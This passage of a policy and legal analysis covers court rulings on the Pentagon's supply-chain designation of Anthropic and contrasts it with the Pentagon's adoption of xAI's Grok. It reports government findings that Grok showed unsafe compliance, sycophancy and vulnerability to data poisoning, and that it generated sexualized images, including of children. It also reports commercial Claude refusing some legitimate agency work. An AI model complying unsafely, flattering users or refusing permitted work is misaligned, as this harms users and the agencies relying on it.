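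Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing, and a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She ruled against the order because it was retaliatory and came without a hearing, and did not decide that a president could never tell agencies to drop a vendor. On the claim that agencies had acted without authority, she ruled for five of them, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the evidence did not show that they had made final decisions. She ruled for four other bodies on every claim because they had taken no part.

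### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. But at the May argument, Judge Karen Henderson, a member of the panel, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Courthouse News reported.

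On September 25 Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, upheld the designation over Henderson's dissent. The fullest outside account of their reasoning is *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. The majority held that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" when a case depends on assessments of national security. Lin had also accepted the need for deference, but found no specific reason to suspect sabotage.

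Most of the disagreement was about the meaning of two verbs in Section 4713. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy, and the majority's test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a vendor can be a supply-chain risk if it might design a product not to do something the agency wants. Anthropic fits that description because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

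Because of this test, the evidence that badly hurt the government in California did not decide the case in Washington. Jones Walker had predicted in the spring that the technical case for the Section 4713 designation would fail if the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model. But the majority's definition doesn't require that ability, because the restrictions are already in the model when Anthropic delivers it.

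Henderson's dissent concerned only the definition. Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, looked at the law's history in Congress, and concluded that the statute targets "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Henderson warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

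Henderson's reading seems the better one, although the text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in Section 4713 where it had written "an adversary" in Section 3252, and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and courts commonly read a catch-all phrase in light of the words before it. The neutral meaning also covers too much, because every software maker skillfully arranges its product and nearly every product blocks some uses. Nearly every software supplier would then meet the definition, and the real limit would be the agency's own finding that an exclusion is necessary, on which judges defer.

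In its summary, the majority rejected the constitutional claims. It found no due process violation because the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair chance to contest it. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not in retaliation for the company's support for AI regulation.

### How far the rulings conflict

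Both courts could be right about the meaning of supply-chain risk, because they applied different statutes. Section 3252, which Lin applied, requires an adversary who might subvert a system, while Section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit applied, requires only a person who might manipulate a product. Lin also said Hegseth had skipped steps that Section 3252 requires, such as discussing milder measures in the letters to Congress. Neither ruling cancels the other, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under Section 4713 even though it cannot do so under Section 3252. Anthropic's victory therefore helps it most with civilian agencies and commercial customers.

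The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both determinations on the same day after the same quarrel, but Lin found punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found a failed negotiation. They differed partly because Lin considered the designation together with the president's ban and Hegseth's post. Retaliation is easier to see in an order that stops the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude than in one that removes Claude from military systems. The courts also described the speech differently. The D.C. Circuit denied that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for favoring regulation, while Lin mainly found that it had punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon in public. But Lin also held that the formal designation was retaliatory, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's account of the Pentagon's motive.

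The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Section 4713 lets the government delay a hearing for an "urgent national security interest", which Section 3252 does not mention, but a statute cannot excuse the government from the Constitution. In its request for a suspension, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. Those positions can be consistent, since a buyer can need time to replace a risky product, but they make it hard to see why the Pentagon could not have spent a week or two hearing Anthropic's answer.

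### Ordinary license terms and the request for a rehearing

Trade groups had supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a joint brief, Industry Trade Associations (2026). After the ruling, CCIA argued that the majority had confused open license terms with hostile acts. Its concern extends beyond AI safety, because software companies routinely limit the number of users, forbid reverse engineering, or prohibit uses they have not tested. An agency that disliked such a term could now, in principle, treat the vendor as a supply-chain risk instead of negotiating or buying elsewhere. ACT (2026), an association of small app developers, told the California court that its members could not afford to replace their code or AI agents "whenever a particular vendor falls out of favor".

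These groups represent software vendors, and their fear may prove exaggerated. An agency head must still declare in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. The majority also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused and to a dispute during a live operation, which most license terms would never produce. But under the majority's definition, a vendor cannot protect itself by acting openly and in good faith, the two grounds on which the California court had distinguished Anthropic from a saboteur.

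Anthropic made this a central point when it asked on October 13 for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier cases and Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that American businesses risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands if the decision stands.

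The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on April 2. It did not ask for an emergency suspension, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit would also hear any appeal from the August decision. Morse predicted in November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take up the pending rehearing request. Morse noted that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

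## How Grok was treated and what commentators made of the contrast

The Pentagon was bringing xAI into its supply chain while it was removing Anthropic. Both companies had received the same kind of agreement in July 2025. By then, the National Security Agency had found security problems with Grok, whereas the Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about Claude until March 2026.

### Grok's path onto classified networks

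In early July 2025, Grok produced a series of antisemitic posts on Musk's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". Days later, xAI received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received agreements at the same time, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

xAI was a surprising choice for the award. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to pursue Grok, and a former defense employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition to the group. In *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in classified systems*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the NBC report as saying that xAI lacked the "reputation or track record" that usually leads to such contracts. Musk's political connections do not obviously explain the award either. Fortune (2025) pointed out that during a public quarrel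 with Musk in June, Trump had threatened to cut all of Musk's government contracts.

In September 2025 GSA announced a deal offering Grok to any federal agency for 42 cents. Rivals had similar near-free offers. In December the Pentagon agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil, with a launch planned for early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. Hegseth promoted the plan in January along with his AI strategy.

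On February 23, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), xAI agreed to allow all lawful uses. Hegseth therefore went into the meeting with a second supplier under contract, though officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

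On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, alongside OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. Grok, branded as Starshield AI, did not reach GenAI.mil until August 31, the same day as ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

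Despite these agreements, federal agencies appear to make little use of Grok. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined more than 400 federal uses of AI that named a vendor. Only three involved Grok or xAI, compared with 234 for OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Claude. The inventory behind these figures has gaps and excludes the Pentagon, but a Pentagon source told Reuters that many staff there preferred other tools. xAI also lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs because, according to another source, Grok did not meet the requirements.

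The Justice Department gave a very different account in June, when it asked a court to dismiss a pollution lawsuit against xAI's data centers. It called Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security" and said Grok was one of just three models suited to critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks, as Kanu (2026) reported in *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. The department also said the military had used Grok in its attack on Iran, in which US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

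That figure is weak evidence of Grok's own role. In the sworn statement behind the filing, Pentagon official Stanley credited the strikes to Palantir's Maven system, which also used Claude during the campaign. Stanley separately praised the efficiency Grok had made possible, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. The filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions.

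### The evidence against Grok

The best-known objection to Grok is that, in late 2025 and early 2026, it let X users alter ordinary photographs to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in a few days, including some 23,000 of children. Regulators in the European Union and Britain opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. Musk said he was committed to preventing child exploitation, and xAI limited the image tools to paying customers.

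These images came from a consumer product, and the Pentagon was buying a separate government version, so they are better evidence about xAI as a company than about how Grok would summarize a logistics report. Branch (2026) argued in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* that the harm was foreseeable because Musk had marketed Grok as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other models refused. Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that has campaigned against federal use of Grok.

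Government officials raised concerns that bear more directly on military use. Most of what the public knows about them comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on February 27, the day of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. Other outlets mainly repeated the Journal's reporting. For instance, Wilkins's *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk’s Erratic and Sycophantic Grok* recounted that the warnings reached the head of GSA and that the agency considered Grok too sycophantic (too ready to agree with its user) and too easy to manipulate.

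A GSA team's safety report on Grok found that the failures were not limited to rare cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". That finding applies to Grok without added safeguards, and an agency can add its own. GSA nevertheless kept Grok off USAi, largely over safety, according to the Journal's sources.

People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said recent tests showed it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. The Pentagon's December announcement had promised staff "real-time global insights" from X through Grok. Anyone can post on X, including a foreign intelligence service, so this feature could give an adversary a related way to influence Grok's answers.

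In a classified review from November 2024, the National Security Agency found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Claude. The finding put some parts of the Pentagon off using Grok, though it may be out of date because xAI has since replaced its models. Officials in the Pentagon's AI office had also complained that xAI did too little red teaming (attacking its own model to find weaknesses) and made its training data hard to trace. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that had circulated memos about Grok's problems. He resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

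The Journal relied heavily on unnamed sources, but the officials who replied did not dispute their account. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was "excited" to have xAI, "one of America's national champion frontier AI companies". GSA's Josh Gruenbaum said the agency had followed its procedures for reviewing models. xAI did not respond to the Journal, Axios or Reuters.

In February a coalition of more than 30 organizations urged the White House Office of Management and Budget to bar Grok from federal agencies. Public Citizen says in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* that this was its third such letter. On March 15 Warren asked Hegseth for the xAI agreement, for any test results, and for the safeguards against leaks, data poisoning and mistaken targeting.

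The Pentagon later addressed part of this concern by clearing Grok for Impact Level 5, its highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. That grade certifies the cloud environment that holds the data, so it is a reason to worry less about leaks, but it does not show whether Grok flatters analysts or repeats planted falsehoods.

### Commentators who compared the two

Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, made the most detailed comparison in a March 2026 essay, published by Nextgov as *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* and by Defense One as *Pentagon leaders called Claude AI 'woke.' Tests show otherwise*. In 2025 she had asked several leading models more than 80 questions from two political quizzes, repeating the quizzes with each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 regularly declined to take a position, although its predecessor had answered readily. Grok's answers shifted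 toward Musk's views. Wirtschafter saw "obvious double standards" in the government's decision to exclude Claude as "woke" while adopting Grok without pressing it to be neutral.

Wirtschafter acknowledged that quizzes are a crude way to measure bias, that chatbots are sensitive to wording, and that the industry has no agreed test. Even so, her results are good evidence against the claim that Claude was politically slanted. They have less to do with the two limits. Claude stayed neutral by refusing to choose, and replied that it would not do so "no matter how many times you ask". An official who objects to vendors training refusals into their models might see this as another example of the problem.

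Others compared the models' quality. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Journal that he did not believe Grok and Claude were "peers in performance" across everything the military needs. The legal blog Simple Justice, in *AI on the Pentagon's Precipice* (2026), said that the Pentagon could have bought Grok from the start, though Grok was "nowhere near as good as Claude". The blog said the Pentagon instead chose Claude, with conditions attached, and then tried to escape them.

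R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* argues that the xAI deal mattered because it gave the government an alternative. The Pentagon could have let Anthropic's contract lapse and turned to xAI, with OpenAI and Google close behind. This is a strong argument against the designation, but it does not depend on Grok being safe.

Much other commentary covers only one company. Branch's essays are about Grok, while the Pentagon's defenders mostly argued about Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* predicted that the government would use another system, as it did when Palantir took over a military drone project that Google had left after staff protests. The political scientist Amy Zegart objected that nobody had elected Anthropic. The economist David R. Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*,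 replied that nobody elects army recruits either, and that they are free not to join. His reply is a good defense of a company's right to refuse a sale, but it is weaker for a company whose product the military already uses, since enlisted soldiers cannot choose their operations. Anthropic, however, had stated its conditions before it signed.

### The same four questions for both vendors

| | Anthropic and Claude | xAI and Grok | What the Pentagon did with the answer |
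|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model perform? | Hegseth praised it, and engineers at the Pentagon's research agency favored it for coding | Allen rated it below Claude; officials found it good at playing an enemy in war games | Praised both models; Claude's quality did not save it |
| How does it behave in tests? | The National Security Agency did not find the concerns it found with Grok; commercial Claude refused some legitimate work | Reviewers reported unsafe compliance and vulnerability to data poisoning | Cited no failed test of Claude Gov; went ahead with Grok despite the warnings |
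| What has the vendor done? | Argued in public; an executive asked about the use of Claude in an operation | Did little red teaming, according to officials; restricted image tools only after an outcry | Counted Anthropic's conduct against it; called xAI a "national champion" |
| What do its terms forbid? | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Nothing lawful, under the standard xAI accepted | Treated the terms as decisive for both |

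The last row predicts both outcomes. The Pentagon accepted the vendor that agreed to all lawful uses and rejected the one that did not, even though the rejected model had the better record on performance and tests. The row on conduct shows the greatest difference in treatment. Michael's risk memo discussed Anthropic's press statements at length, but neither Parnell's statement nor the August Department of War release on Grok mentioned xAI's safety record.

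### Whether the Pentagon applied a double standard

The charge of inconsistency fails if the Pentagon's only criterion was freedom of use. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, in Tech Policy Press, quotes Hegseth as saying in a January speech at SpaceX, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Grok met that condition and Claude did not.

The condition is also defensible. The Pentagon can work around many technical faults by adding filters, keeping a model away from targeting, or checking its answers against another model's, but it cannot lawfully work around a contract term that forbids the task. A buyer with several suppliers might reasonably prefer a flawed tool it can use freely to a better one with restrictions. Hegseth's strategy had openly accepted some "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed.

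But the designation rested on a claim about security, so the evidence about Grok should count too. Wirtschafter noted that Musk had publicly pushed through a "fix" after disliking one of Grok's answers. The government feared that Anthropic might change its model to suit its owner's convictions, and Musk actually did this with Grok. A model that outsiders can easily poison is also closer to the sabotage that worried Congress in 2010 than an openly stated contract term is.

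The Pentagon could answer that it had less reason to fear interference from xAI, which, unlike Anthropic, had shown no wish to limit military operations. That is a fair point about motive, but it does not address data poisoning, where the danger comes from someone other than the vendor. It also fits poorly with the D.C. Circuit's test, under which a vendor's motive is irrelevant.

The Pentagon also argued that adding Grok would prevent "vendor lock", or dependence on a single company. Losing Claude works against that aim. If only three models are fit for critical classified work, as the Justice Department told the court, each remaining supplier becomes harder to drop when its model proves unreliable.

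GSA's conduct is harder to defend than the Pentagon's. It kept Grok off USAi because of what its reviewers had found, which is the right way to use a safety record. It then suspended Claude from the same service with no comparable finding. The argument about freedom to fight wars does not apply to GSA, which is a civilian buyer.

### What the buying rules count

Federal rules already make safety a criterion for civilian agencies. Two OMB memoranda from 2025, M-25-21 and M-25-22, require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, keep monitoring it, and stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks. A July 2025 executive order also tells agencies to buy only models that are reliable and free of ideological bias. Branch argued in the Yale Journal on Regulation that Grok plainly fails these standards. An earlier Tech Policy Press article, *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok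 AI*, called on OMB to suspend Grok and publish any tests behind GSA's decision to offer it.

The rules apply to particular uses, so a vendor's bad record does not automatically disqualify it. Drafting a social media post with Grok may not be high-impact. The complaint is stronger for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons safety. Branch found that the Energy Department was piloting Grok there while the department's inventory listed the testing and impact assessment as "in-progress".

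The memoranda do not cover national security systems. For those, the Pentagon instead considers a vendor's terms, under its "any lawful use" rule. The May agreements extended that principle to eight companies. The civilian rules therefore give agencies grounds to reject Grok for its behavior, while the Pentagon's rule gives it grounds to reject Claude because of the uses Anthropic forbids.

### Whether Grok's critics can object to Anthropic's treatment

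Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned Grok's access to classified systems on March 15, then wrote to Hegseth on March 23 about "what appears to be retaliation" against Anthropic (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). A defender of the Pentagon could ask why an agency should weigh xAI's record but not Anthropic's.

The government should weigh both. Anyone who wants Grok barred for its behavior in tests has to accept that Claude's refusals at the CDC count too, and that an agency may ask whether a vendor's convictions will affect its product. A critic who cites Grok's political slant also cannot say that the government should ignore a model's politics. Hegseth objected to Claude's politics, so his disagreement with such a critic is over the evidence.

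Grok's critics can still object to the Pentagon's reasons for penalizing Anthropic and to the penalty itself. Test results and weak red teaming bear on whether a product is safe to use, but an executive's criticism of the Pentagon in the press mostly does not. Musk's political statements would be just as poor a reason to reject Grok. Public Citizen asked agencies to stop using Grok themselves, while Hegseth went further with Claude by also barring contractors from using it in their military work. A critic who wanted the same penalty for xAI would have to meet the standard that Anthropic's supporters demanded, which included evidence of a threat to government systems and a chance for the company to reply.

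If the Pentagon's defenders think elected officials may decide which vendors to trust, they would also have to accept a later administration excluding Grok over its safety record, even though xAI agreed to allow all lawful uses. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of Section 4713, that administration might not need to show that xAI meant any harm.
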